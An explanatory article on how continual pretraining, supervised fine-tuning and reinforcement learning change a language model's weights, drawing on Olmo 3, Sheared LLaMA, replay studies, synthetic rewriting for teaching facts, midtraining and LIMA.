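# Continual pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning: how three ways of changing a language model's weights differ

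## What does it mean to change a language model's weights?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It contains billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. Training sets these numbers. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train the model to predict trillions of words from web pages, scientific papers and computer code. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer people. Given a question about the capital of France, it might continue with a question about the capital of Germany, as Nathan Lambert points out in the RLHF Book, a textbook on the later stages of training.

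Developers have three main ways to change a model's weights again to turn it into an assistant or make it better at writing code. Continual pretraining is further training on raw text. In 2023, for example, researchers made Sheared LLaMA by removing parts of a larger model and training the smaller model that remained on more documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training on prompts with example answers. LIMA, also from 2023, used only 1,000 examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, which are scored by a program or from human judgement, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used RL in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. All three methods adjust the weights using nearly the same arithmetic.

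### Tokens, loss and gradient

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each point in a text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, then a full stop 0.9, then the token that ends the answer 0.8. The complete answer has probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432. For an answer of several thousand tokens, the product is too small to work with easily, so calculations add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Here the log-probability is −0.51 − 0.11 − 0.22 = −0.84.

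The next-token loss, or cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.51 for a probability of 0.6, 4.61 for a probability of 0.01, and 0 for a probability of 1. The average loss over a text measures how badly the model predicts it, and training lowers this average.

A tiny increase in any one weight raises or lowers the loss a little. The gradient is the list of these rates of change, one for each weight. A gradient step moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

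new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The learning rate sets the length of the step. According to the RLHF Book, SFT usually uses a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than pretraining, because small datasets and a strong starting point make smaller steps safer. In practice, developers average the gradient over a batch of texts and the software rescales the step for each weight, but the principle is the same.

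A toy model can illustrate one step. It has a single weight, w, and two possible answers, "yes" and "no". The probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−w)), so at w = 0 both answers have probability 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability of "yes" is one minus the probability of "yes", which is also 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, a step in favour of "yes" raises w to 0.5 and the probability of "yes" to 0.62. Multiplying the gradient by −1 instead lowers w to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38. A real model has billions of weights, and each one helps predict many other texts, so a step that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of unrelated answers.

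### The model as a policy

In reinforcement learning (RL), a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy in which the prompt is the situation and the answer is the action. The probability of answer y given prompt x is usually written π(y | x). In classic RL problems, such as a thermostat that switches a heater on and off, each action changes the situation for the next one. The RLHF Book explains that the standard setup for language models is simpler. A prompt comes from a dataset, the whole answer counts as one action, and the episode ends. Training an agent that uses tools over many turns brings back some of the complexity of classic RL problems.

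Training is on-policy when its text comes from the current model, and off-policy when the text comes from anywhere else, such as a website, a human writer or another model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe an intermediate case in *Olmo 3*, their account of a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In their larger RL run, the machines that generated answers could lag up to eight steps behind the machines that updated the weights, so answers could come from a slightly outdated copy of the model.

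To say how far training has moved a policy, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same answers it is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all answers y of P(y) × log[P(y) / Q(y)]

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping P and Q changes the result. Take a model that gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and suppose training moves it to 0.99 and 0.01. Then:

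- KL(after‖before) = 0.99 × log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.5) = 0.64
- KL(before‖after) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01) = 1.61

Each direction averages over the answers produced by the distribution named first. The trained model hardly ever produces B, so B's term has little effect on the first figure. In the second, the logarithm for B is multiplied by 0.5 instead of 0.01, so the fiftyfold drop in B's probability dominates the sum. If training reduces B's probability to zero, the first figure reaches only 0.69, while the second becomes infinite.

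Training uses both directions of KL divergence. Many RL recipes subtract a penalty proportional to KL(current model‖starting model) from the reward to stop the policy from drifting, though Ettinger and colleagues left it out and found that training stayed stable. The next-token loss uses the opposite direction, since its average equals KL(training text‖model) plus a constant. It therefore heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to something the training text contains.

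### One update rule

Every step on any of the three routes has this form:

change in weights ∝ sum over pieces of text of (multiplier × gradient of the log-probability of that text)

The gradient gives the direction that makes the text more likely. The multiplier's sign determines whether the update moves in that direction or the opposite one, and its size determines how strongly. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the gradients for SFT and RL next to each other, and the log-probability term is the same in both. The three methods differ in which text they use, which tokens count and what the multiplier is.

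| Route | Where the text comes from | Which tokens count | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual pretraining | Documents, code and other raw text | All | The same positive number throughout |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers by people or by other models | Usually the answer only | The same positive number throughout |
| Reinforcement learning | Answers sampled from the model itself | The answer only | The advantage: positive, negative or zero |

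The first two rows are similar. SFT keeps the pretraining loss but changes the data, and developers also mask the prompt so that the model isn't trained to predict what users will ask. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study that reran the later training stages of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, divides the methods the same way, using cross-entropy for midtraining, cross-entropy on the assistant's tokens for SFT, and a policy gradient for RL.

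The advantage in the third row is an answer's score minus a baseline. Olmo 3 generated eight answers to each prompt, and the baseline was their average score. If two of the eight solve a maths problem and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets a multiplier of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every multiplier is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the weight update. Ettinger and colleagues discarded such groups.

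Small changes in how the multiplier is calculated matter. A common variant divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. A correct answer then gets a multiplier of about 2.6 if it is the only one in a group of eight, and 1 if half the group is correct. Without the division, the multipliers are 0.875 and 0.5. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the division because it inflates the influence of questions that are far too hard or far too easy. They also stopped pushing a token's probability up once it had risen by more than 27 percent, or down once it had fallen by more than 20 percent.

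In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), scores come from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's comparisons of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they come from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct or the code passes tests. Olmo 3's training combined automatic checks for maths, code and instruction-following with scores from another language model for general chat.

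Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, doesn't fit neatly into any one row. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a positive multiplier on the better answer and a negative one on the worse, and it needs no fresh answers from the model being trained. For Olmo 3, the better answers came from Qwen 3 32B, a model from Alibaba, and the worse ones from a version roughly fifty times smaller. Further SFT on Qwen 3 32B's answers made the Olmo model worse, but DPO on pairs of such answers and bad ones improved it. The good answers were off-policy in both cases, so the gain most likely came from the contrast between good and bad answers. SFT can't provide that contrast because its multiplier is constant and positive.

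### The stages of one open model

Few developers publish every stage of their training. Olmo 3 is still the most useful complete example, because the newer suite in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) contains only base models. The figures below are for Olmo 3 Think 32B, which has 32 billion weights and generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

| Stage | Route | Amount | Peak learning rate |
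|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Training from scratch | 5.5 trillion tokens | 0.0006 |
| Midtraining | Continual pretraining | Two runs of 100 billion tokens, weights averaged | 0.0002 |
| Long-context extension | Continual pretraining | 100 billion tokens | 0.0002 |
| SFT | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million examples, 45.2 billion tokens | 0.0001 and 0.00005, weights averaged |
| DPO | Preference pairs | 200,000 pairs | 0.00000007 |
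| RL | Reinforcement learning | 750 steps, 768,000 sampled answers | 0.000002 |

(The SFT stage made two passes over its examples, and the published settings leave open whether the token total counts one pass or both.)

Pretraining used far more tokens than any later stage. Each midtraining run used about a fiftieth as many, and SFT used even fewer. The RL stage is harder to compare by token count. Its 768,000 answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, for a total of over 7.7 billion. But all the tokens in an answer share one score, whereas in the earlier stages every token that counts toward the loss is a separate target. RL therefore provides far less information per token about how to change the weights.

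Reinforcement learning also requires the model to produce text before it can learn from it. Ettinger and colleagues used 20 of their 28 eight-GPU machines to generate answers, and the machines that updated the weights still spent three quarters of their time waiting. The first RL run took about five days, and after the release they continued it for another 21 days to make Olmo 3.1 Think. Going by the durations they report, the two runs together used about 140,000 GPU-hours, compared with nearly a million for pretraining. The RLHF Book puts RL's share of compute at only about 5 percent for DeepSeek R1, which popularised RLVR in early 2025, and predicts that RL's share will keep growing.

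### Where the routes overlap

Each of the three names covers a family of procedures, and people use the names more loosely than the table suggests. "Continual pretraining" and "continued pretraining" mean the same thing. Wolfe (2026) observes in *Notes on Midtraining* that people tend to say "continued pretraining" when they specialise a finished model, often another organisation's, and "midtraining" when the stage was part of the original plan, between general pretraining and post-training (the collective name for SFT, RL and related methods). The two are implemented in much the same way, so midtraining is best understood as a kind of continual pretraining with selected data and a fixed place in the training sequence.

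The data also overlaps. Olmo 3's midtraining mix deliberately included instructions and worked chains of reasoning, which are typical of SFT data. A base model trained on such a mix has already been trained on a lot of assistant-like text, so it is harder to tell what the later stages added. Developers also often use rejection sampling, in which they sample answers from their own model, keep the ones that pass a check and run SFT on them. The training text is then largely the model's own, but the loss is still the SFT loss, so "on-policy" does not mean the same thing as "RL".

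The order of the stages also varies. Ettinger and colleagues also ran RL directly on their base model, without SFT. DeepSeek R1 went through SFT and RL, then both again in the same order. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 from an existing model, Kimi-K2.5, using continued pretraining on code, a short SFT phase and then RL. According to Wolfe, more continued pretraining led to better results after RL. Some methods combine SFT and RL within one answer. Jiang and colleagues describe a technique that takes the opening of a reference solution, has the model write the rest, and applies the SFT loss to the first part and the RL loss to the second.

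## What does continual pretraining change?

Continual pretraining uses the same next-token loss on every token as the original pretraining, but on different documents. Its effect therefore depends on what the documents contain, how often they repeat the same content, how much text from earlier training developers mix in, and how large the weight updates are.

The amount of text varies widely. Researchers who want to teach a model a few hundred articles may generate 100 million tokens about them, while the developers of Intern-S1, a scientific model, used 5 trillion tokens. Others skip the stage altogether. Google's medical model MedGemma had no further pretraining on text, as Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*

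### Restarting a finished model

By the end of pretraining, the learning rate has usually fallen to about a tenth of its peak. A model trained further at that rate learns new material slowly because each update to its weights is small. Developers therefore often raise the learning rate again over the first steps, which is called re-warming, and then let it decay a second time. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023), an early study of the technique, tested it on a model with 410 million weights.

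Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested re-warming on far more data. They pretrained a model with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection, while the learning rate fell from 0.0003 to 0.00003. Then they trained it on 200 billion tokens of German web pages. Keeping the learning rate at 0.00003 preserved the model's English best but taught it the least German. Re-warming the rate to 0.0003 and decaying it again taught the model considerably more German but damaged its English more. Doubling or halving the peak rate shifted this balance slightly, and the length of the warm-up had little effect.

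A short extension may need a smaller increase in the learning rate when training restarts. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024) extended a model's training from 8 trillion to 8.3 trillion tokens and tried peak learning rates of about one to one and a half times the rate at which pretraining had ended.

The damage to the model's English has a simple cause. The next-token loss penalizes bad predictions only on text in the current data, so with no English in the batches, nothing stops the model from getting worse at it. The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing some of the old training data into the new. Ibrahim and colleagues kept the total number of tokens fixed, so each replayed token took the place of a German one:

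| Share of replayed Pile text | Loss on the Pile | Loss on German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Trained from scratch on both datasets | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Before the German training, the model's loss on the Pile was 2.17, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11 percent for the correct next token. German training without replay lowered that probability to 3 percent. Replaying 1 percent prevented about half of the increase in loss and barely raised the loss on German. With 25 percent replay, the average of the two losses matched that of a model trained from scratch on both datasets. The approach also worked for a larger model with a milder change of data. When a model with 10 billion weights moved from the Pile to a newer English collection with 5 percent replay, its average loss came within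 0.02 of the average loss from full retraining. The update took 300 billion tokens, half as many as retraining.

The best share of old documents depends on the data, and developers usually find it by trial and error. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to set it during training. The software scores each candidate document by the model's current loss minus a reference loss. For an old document, the reference is the loss before the new training began, so the score starts at zero and rises only if the model forgets. For a new document, the reference comes from a copy of the model that has already trained fully on the new data, so the score shows how much is left to learn. The software then fills each batch with the highest-scoring documents, whether old or new.

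This method and a fixed 10 percent replay adapted a 12-billion-weight Nemotron model to legal text equally well, but the loss on general text rose by 0.071 with this method and by 0.125 with fixed replay. On German, replay came to 24 percent of the data, a share that was not set in advance, and most of it went to the kinds of text the model was forgetting fastest. The method needs extra computation for the reference copy and the scoring. Its benefit on test questions was also smaller for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, whose original training data isn't public, so Thede and colleagues had to replay another developer's data.

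### Sheared LLaMA: cutting a model down and training what remains

Continual pretraining can also repair a model after some of its weights are removed. Small models were in demand in 2023 because they are cheap to run, but training one from scratch took around a trillion tokens. *Sheared LLaMA* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2023) instead started from LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 6.7 billion weights, removed more than half of them, and trained the rest on raw text.

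A model of this type is a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The hidden dimension is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token as it passes through the layers. The intermediate dimension is the width of the feed-forward block. Xia and colleagues chose the target shapes in advance, copying them with small changes from existing small models:

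| | LLaMA2-7B | Sheared LLaMA 2.7B | Sheared LLaMA 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 24 |
| Hidden dimension | 4,096 | 2,560 | 2,048 |
| Intermediate dimension | 11,008 | 6,912 | 5,504 |
| Attention heads per layer | 32 | 20 | 16 |

To decide which parts to keep, they gave every layer, head and dimension a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. A mask of 0 has the same effect as deleting the part. They trained the masks together with the weights on 0.4 billion tokens, using the next-token loss plus a penalty for missing the target shape. For the heads in one layer, where z is a head's mask and H is the target number of heads, the penalty is

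λ × (sum of z − H) + φ × (sum of z − H)²

Training adjusts the weights and masks to lower the total loss, and adjusts λ and φ to raise it. The penalty for missing the target shape therefore grows until the model has that shape. The masks come from a distribution that strongly favours values at or near 0 and 1, so nearly every part ends up clearly kept or clearly removed. At the end, Xia and colleagues deleted the parts with low mask values, which left an ordinary, smaller model.

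The pruned model was much worse than the original. In a trial using about 5 billion tokens in total, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was 10.29 after 0.4 billion tokens of pruning. Another 4.4 billion tokens of ordinary training reduced it to 7.32. Pruning determined which weights were kept, and most of the recovery came from adjusting the remaining weights, although the weights also change while the masks are training. Using 1.6 billion tokens for pruning instead lowered the final perplexity to 7.08, but a pruning step takes about five times as long as an ordinary one.

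For the final models, Xia and colleagues trained on 50 billion tokens from RedPajama, an open collection with seven domains, including web pages, books and code. The pruned model recovered unevenly. Its loss on code from GitHub soon fell below the level they were aiming for, while its loss on C4, a large set of web pages, stayed well above. They responded with dynamic batch loading, which gives more data to the domains that lag. They first estimated what loss a LLaMA2 model of the target size would have reached in each domain if Meta had trained one, by extrapolating from the three larger LLaMA2 models. Every 400 steps, the software measured how far the pruned model was above that reference and updated each domain's share of the data:

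new share ∝ old share × exp(current loss − reference loss)

A domain whose loss has reached its reference counts as having a gap of zero. If two domains each supply half the data, and one is 0.2 above its reference while the other has a gap of zero, the first domain's share rises to 55 percent and keeps rising at later checks for as long as the gap lasts. Over the 1.3B model's whole run, C4 made up 49.2 percent of the data, compared with 15 percent in RedPajama, and Stack Exchange made up 1 percent, compared with 2 percent. The losses fell more evenly across domains than they did with the original shares, and the model did better on test questions.

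Sheared LLaMA 2.7B averaged 56.7 on 11 tests of common sense, reading and knowledge. OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, trained from scratch on a trillion tokens, scored 55.7, and Sheared LLaMA matched it with about 3 percent of the compute. LLaMA2-7B scored 64.6, so the further training didn't recover all of the original model's performance. The loss was especially large in code. On a programming test, the 2.7B model solved 9.2 percent of the problems within five attempts, compared with 23.8 percent for LLaMA2-7B. Less than 1 percent of the data in the further training was GitHub code.

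The 3 percent figure leaves out the 2 trillion tokens Meta had already used to train LLaMA2-7B. Xia and colleagues reply that Sheared LLaMA 1.3B slightly outscores TinyLlama, a model of similar size trained on 3 trillion tokens, which is more than Meta's tokens and theirs combined. But training a 7B model takes about six times as much compute per token as training TinyLlama, so LLaMA2-7B took roughly four times as much compute in total. Pruning saves a lot of compute for anyone who already has the large model, but the results don't show that training a large model in order to prune it would take less compute than training a small one from scratch.

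Xia and colleagues also tested whether they could have skipped pruning and trained an existing 3B model, INCITE-Base-3B, further. INCITE started with higher test scores than the pruned model, Sheared LLaMA, but soon levelled off and was overtaken. However, its learning rate peaked at 0.00001, a tenth of Sheared LLaMA's, and it may have levelled off because that rate was too low. Xia and colleagues acknowledged, in light of the research on re-warming, that the rate may not have been the best choice. A preliminary test on much smaller Pythia models also favoured pruning, so pruning may well be the better approach, but the INCITE comparison is weak evidence for it.

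### Teaching new facts through documents

Sheared LLaMA mostly recovered abilities that its parent already had. Teaching a model facts it has never seen is harder. A model can learn to predict a repeated sentence by memorising the order of its words, but this is of little use when someone asks about the fact in other words. If the same fact appears in many wordings, memorising one of them doesn't help the model predict the others, so storing the fact itself becomes more useful.

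O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, isolated this effect with invented facts, such as a metal that melts when it is cooled. They computed the loss only on answers, so their method was SFT, but they compared kinds of text. A model trained repeatedly on the same statement could often state the fact but not apply it. Training on 24 varied examples largely closed that gap. After learning twenty facts one after another, the model correctly answered 46 percent of questions about the earlier ones if the examples were varied, and 1 percent if they were repetitive. Retention depended on how the later facts were written, so repetitive training damages what the model has already learned.

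Developers can have a language model write the variations. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), a model started with a small set of long articles, 1.3 million tokens in total, and generated 455 million tokens describing how the people, places and things in them relate to one another. Training Llama 3 8B on this generated text raised its accuracy on questions about the articles, answered without access to them, from 39.5 to 56.2 percent. Each doubling of the generated text added roughly the same number of percentage points.

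*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) got similar results with a simpler method. It used seven fixed prompts to rewrite each passage in formats such as case studies, discussions and explanations by a teacher. It generated up to 3,200 versions of each of 200 Wikipedia passages, about 4,000 times as much text as the originals. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions about the passages rose from 31.3 to 91.3 percent, almost the same as the original model's accuracy when it could read the passages during the test (91.4 percent). Plain rephrasing with the same number of tokens reached 86.9 percent, so most of the gain did not require varied formats. A rival method that used RL to train the text generator stalled at 74.2 percent, and its outputs were very repetitive.

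Lee and colleagues compared kinds of rewriting more closely, using 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after the training data of their OLMo 2 models ended. In one experiment they resumed the 7B model's own pretraining near its end and inserted text about the documents at each of 100 steps. The total amount of inserted text was the same in every condition. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions:

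| Inserted text | Facts stated in the document | Conclusions that follow from it |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| The original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| The original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Those plus a blog post, a textbook chapter and a Q&A | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Only the blog post, textbook chapter and Q&A | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Explaining the material in other genres helped, even for facts stated outright in the original, while paraphrases barely helped. The model that never saw the originals did best on questions about those facts, though it gave the original wording a lower probability than the other models did. The benefit was almost absent in a model with 1 billion weights and grew with model size. The gains were modest, and even in the best condition the model answered over half of the questions about stated facts wrongly.

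These results seem to contradict earlier reports that paraphrases help a lot. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to batch size. When batches are small, a repeated document makes up much of each batch, and the model overfits and gets worse after about 20 exposures. Paraphrases delay this to about 40 exposures. When batches are large, the unrelated text in each batch already limits overfitting, so paraphrases add little.

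SFT on unfamiliar facts can make a model less accurate on facts it had already learned. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a small Qwen 2.5 model on 16,000 short questions with answers. The model had already learned half of the answers. They tested it on other facts it had learned earlier, which weren't in the training data. Accuracy first rose to 93 percent as the model got used to the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unfamiliar answers. There was no such fall when they left out the unfamiliar questions.

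The damage seems to come from interference between similar items. After learning that an invented city with a realistic name is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities. When random codes replaced the names, it forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that errors increase with the share of unfamiliar facts in the data.

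Training on documents and training on example answers use the same loss, and these experiments also differ in how many wordings they give each fact and how much old text they replay, so they don't show that documents are inherently the safer way to teach facts. *Knowledge-Instruct* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2025) reports that SFT on many synthetic instructions taught new facts well, with less forgetting than continual pretraining on limited data. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a model that quickly lost facts about people it knew while slowly learning about new ones, and replay only partly prevented this. The practical advantage of continual pretraining is that developers can easily add both thousands of rewritten documents and plenty of old text. Some researchers therefore teach the relevant facts through documents first and run SFT afterwards, an approach that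 *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists among the ways to reduce false answers.

### Midtraining as a bridge to later stages

Midtraining applies the same procedure within a model's original training plan. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) reports that this stage takes up 2 to 20 percent of total training in published models. The data usually combines general web text with code, mathematics, instructions and carefully selected web pages. Developers also use the stage to prepare a model for RL on reasoning, or to train it on documents about how an AI should behave.

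Liu and colleagues propose that midtraining helps by moving the model closer to the data of the next stage. They pretrained models with 70 million to 1 billion weights on web text, added a different specialised mix to each run, and then ran SFT on four datasets. For the largest model, a mix with 20 percent code lowered the loss on Python code after SFT from 2.17 to 1.89, and a mix with 12 percent maths lowered it on school maths problems from 0.94 to 0.85. Mixes that didn't match the SFT data had almost no effect, and no mix made much difference to SFT on science questions or on LIMA's general examples, which are closer to ordinary web text.

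The paper measures closeness by comparing how often each token occurs in two datasets. Mixes helped more when they were closer to the SFT data than ordinary web text was by a wider margin, with a correlation of 0.87 for the smallest model. This supports the idea of a bridge, but the same pattern would also appear if midtraining were simply early practice on the target. Better evidence is that the maths mix also reduced forgetting, with a loss on general web text after SFT of 3.02 instead of 3.13. For code at the same model size, that difference was only 0.005.

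A short calculation suggests why a better starting point could reduce forgetting. For small enough steps, Liu and colleagues show that

rise in general loss ≤ −η × (sum over steps of general gradient · SFT gradient) + L × η × (SFT loss at the start − lowest possible SFT loss)

Here η is the learning rate and L measures how sharply the general loss can curve. The first term is negative when the two gradients point in similar directions, so that a step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. The second term shrinks if midtraining has already lowered the SFT loss, because the model has less left to learn. But this is only an upper limit on forgetting, so lowering it doesn't guarantee that the model forgets less.

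They also compared midtraining with a complete switch to specialised data late in pretraining. For a model with 160 million weights, a 20 percent code mix gave a loss of 2.13 on Python after SFT, compared with 2.22 for the switch to pure code. The mix also gave a lower loss on general text, 5.08 compared with 5.37. The pure-code run used about twice as much code in total, so the amount of code doesn't explain the mix's better results. The difference in timing might, because the mix began after 12.6 billion of the 128 billion training tokens and the switch came after 83 billion. A code mix that runs for nine tenths of training is also very different from midtraining as developers practise it.

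When Liu and colleagues varied the timing, a mix with 80 percent code gave the best results if it began early and the worst if it began after 105 billion tokens. They suggest that models become less adaptable as training goes on. But their learning rate followed a cosine curve and had fallen to less than a fifth of its peak by 105 billion tokens. Some of the lost adaptability may therefore come from smaller update steps, and re-warming the learning rate would restore their size.

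## What does supervised fine-tuning on example answers change?

SFT applies the next-token loss to example answers instead of documents, and it can work with far less data. In 2023, 1,000 examples were enough to turn a base model into a fairly good assistant. Researchers still disagree about what the model could have learned from so little training.

### From example answers to weight updates

Each example consists of a prompt and an answer. Software puts them into a chat template, a fixed layout that gives each message a role. The system message holds standing instructions, the user message the request, and the assistant message the answer. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends. When someone uses the finished model, the software puts their request in the same layout and adds the marker that opens an assistant message, so the most likely continuation is an answer. The model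 stops when it produces the closing marker. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter comes with a small demonstration on an OLMo 2 base model with 1 billion weights. Before training, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers concisely and stops.

The loss for one example is

loss = −(sum over answer tokens of log π(token | prompt, earlier answer tokens))

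For the answer "Paris" in the earlier example, this comes to 0.84. The prompt's tokens add nothing to the loss. The model still reads them, though, and a gradient step can change how it processes them. In a longer conversation, developers compute the loss on either the last answer alone or every assistant message. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) takes the second approach, multiplying each token's log-probability by 1 inside assistant messages and by 0 everywhere else.

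SFT can also include prompt tokens in the loss. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives prompt and answer tokens separate weights, which ordinary SFT sets to 0 and 1. It argues that ignoring prompts may make a model worse at understanding unfamiliar ones, and that giving answers full weight may make it overfit to common phrases. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) computes the loss on both prompts and answers, leaving out only the template's tokens. This is almost the same as pretraining on chat transcripts.

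The loss weights all answer tokens equally, but SFT changes the model most where an example departs from what the model would have written. As in the toy model with one weight, the push on a token grows with one minus its probability. Training on a word to which the model already gives a probability of 0.95 therefore changes little, while the push is large if the example starts an answer where the model would probably have written another question.

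Developers also use smaller batches for SFT than for pretraining. For OLMo 2 7B, a pretraining batch held 1,024 rows of 4,096 tokens, while an SFT batch held 256 prompts with their answers. According to the RLHF Book, SFT on about a million prompts can prepare a model very well for RLHF and other later stages, and returns diminish quickly beyond that.

### LIMA: 1,000 selected examples

Large SFT datasets were already common when Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tried a much smaller one. They started from Meta's LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights and used exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in total:

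| Source | Examples | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories from a Reddit writing forum | 150 | 274 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |
| Natural Instructions, a set of language tasks | 50 | 92 |

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a training set meant to combine varied prompts with answers in one consistent style. The researchers took highly rated questions and their top answers from Stack Exchange, then dropped answers that were very short or long, used the first person or referred to other answers. They picked the Reddit stories by hand because the most popular posts there are often jokes. They wrote other answers themselves in a uniform tone, usually acknowledging the question before answering it. Thirteen of their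 prompts were toxic or malicious, and their answers to these refused in part or in full.

The researchers trained the model for 15 passes over the data, but chose the final version by hand from checkpoints between the fifth and tenth passes, after roughly 160 to 310 gradient steps. They couldn't rely on the loss for this choice because, as training went on, the model got worse at predicting unseen Stack Exchange answers while its own answers got better.

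Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 65 percent of comparisons with DaVinci003 (an OpenAI model trained with RLHF), 58 percent with Google's Bard, 46 percent with Anthropic's Claude and 43 percent with GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57 percent. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size trained on the Alpaca dataset's 52,000 examples.

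Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated half as excellent and found that 88 percent met the requirements of the prompt. LIMA responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

To find out why so few examples worked, researchers trained 7-billion-weight models on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange data for quality raised the score by half a point. The filtered data, which covers varied questions, also beat data from wikiHow, where every prompt asks how to do something, although the two sites differ in other ways. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold made no difference. The original 1,000 examples included no multi-turn conversations, and adding 30 raised the share of excellent replies in such conversations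 from 45 to 76 percent.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that good examples take a lot of effort to write, which makes the approach hard to scale up. They also acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, since an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could easily produce a weak answer.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA to test what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, meaning SFT and RLHF, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a question as a forum thread, an exam paper or a helpful reply. On this view, SFT makes the model favour the helpful reply, and a small number of examples should be enough.

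Some further support comes from *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), which describes training on answers with the prompts removed, so that the model can't learn from the examples how an answer relates to a request. The paper concludes that pretrained models already have much of the ability to follow instructions.

LIMA's evidence is weaker than it looks, because people and chatbots judged its answers by preference. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with correct answers instead. They trained one copy of the Llama 3 8B base model on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7 percent of the test problems and the maths version 46.5 percent. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version 84.4 percent of the time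 and the maths version 0.24 percent when comparing their answers to the same problems, so a judge can evidently reward a pleasant style even when the answer is wrong.

They also varied the number of examples from 100 to 10,000 for maths, coding, instruction-following and questions that need several facts. Accuracy followed a power law,

accuracy ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and the task. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplies accuracy by the same factor, at least over the range they tested. To see what was improving, they had GPT-4o sort the mistakes in maths and multi-fact questions. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500 maths problems. So a hundred examples can settle the format without coming close to the accuracy that more examples would bring.

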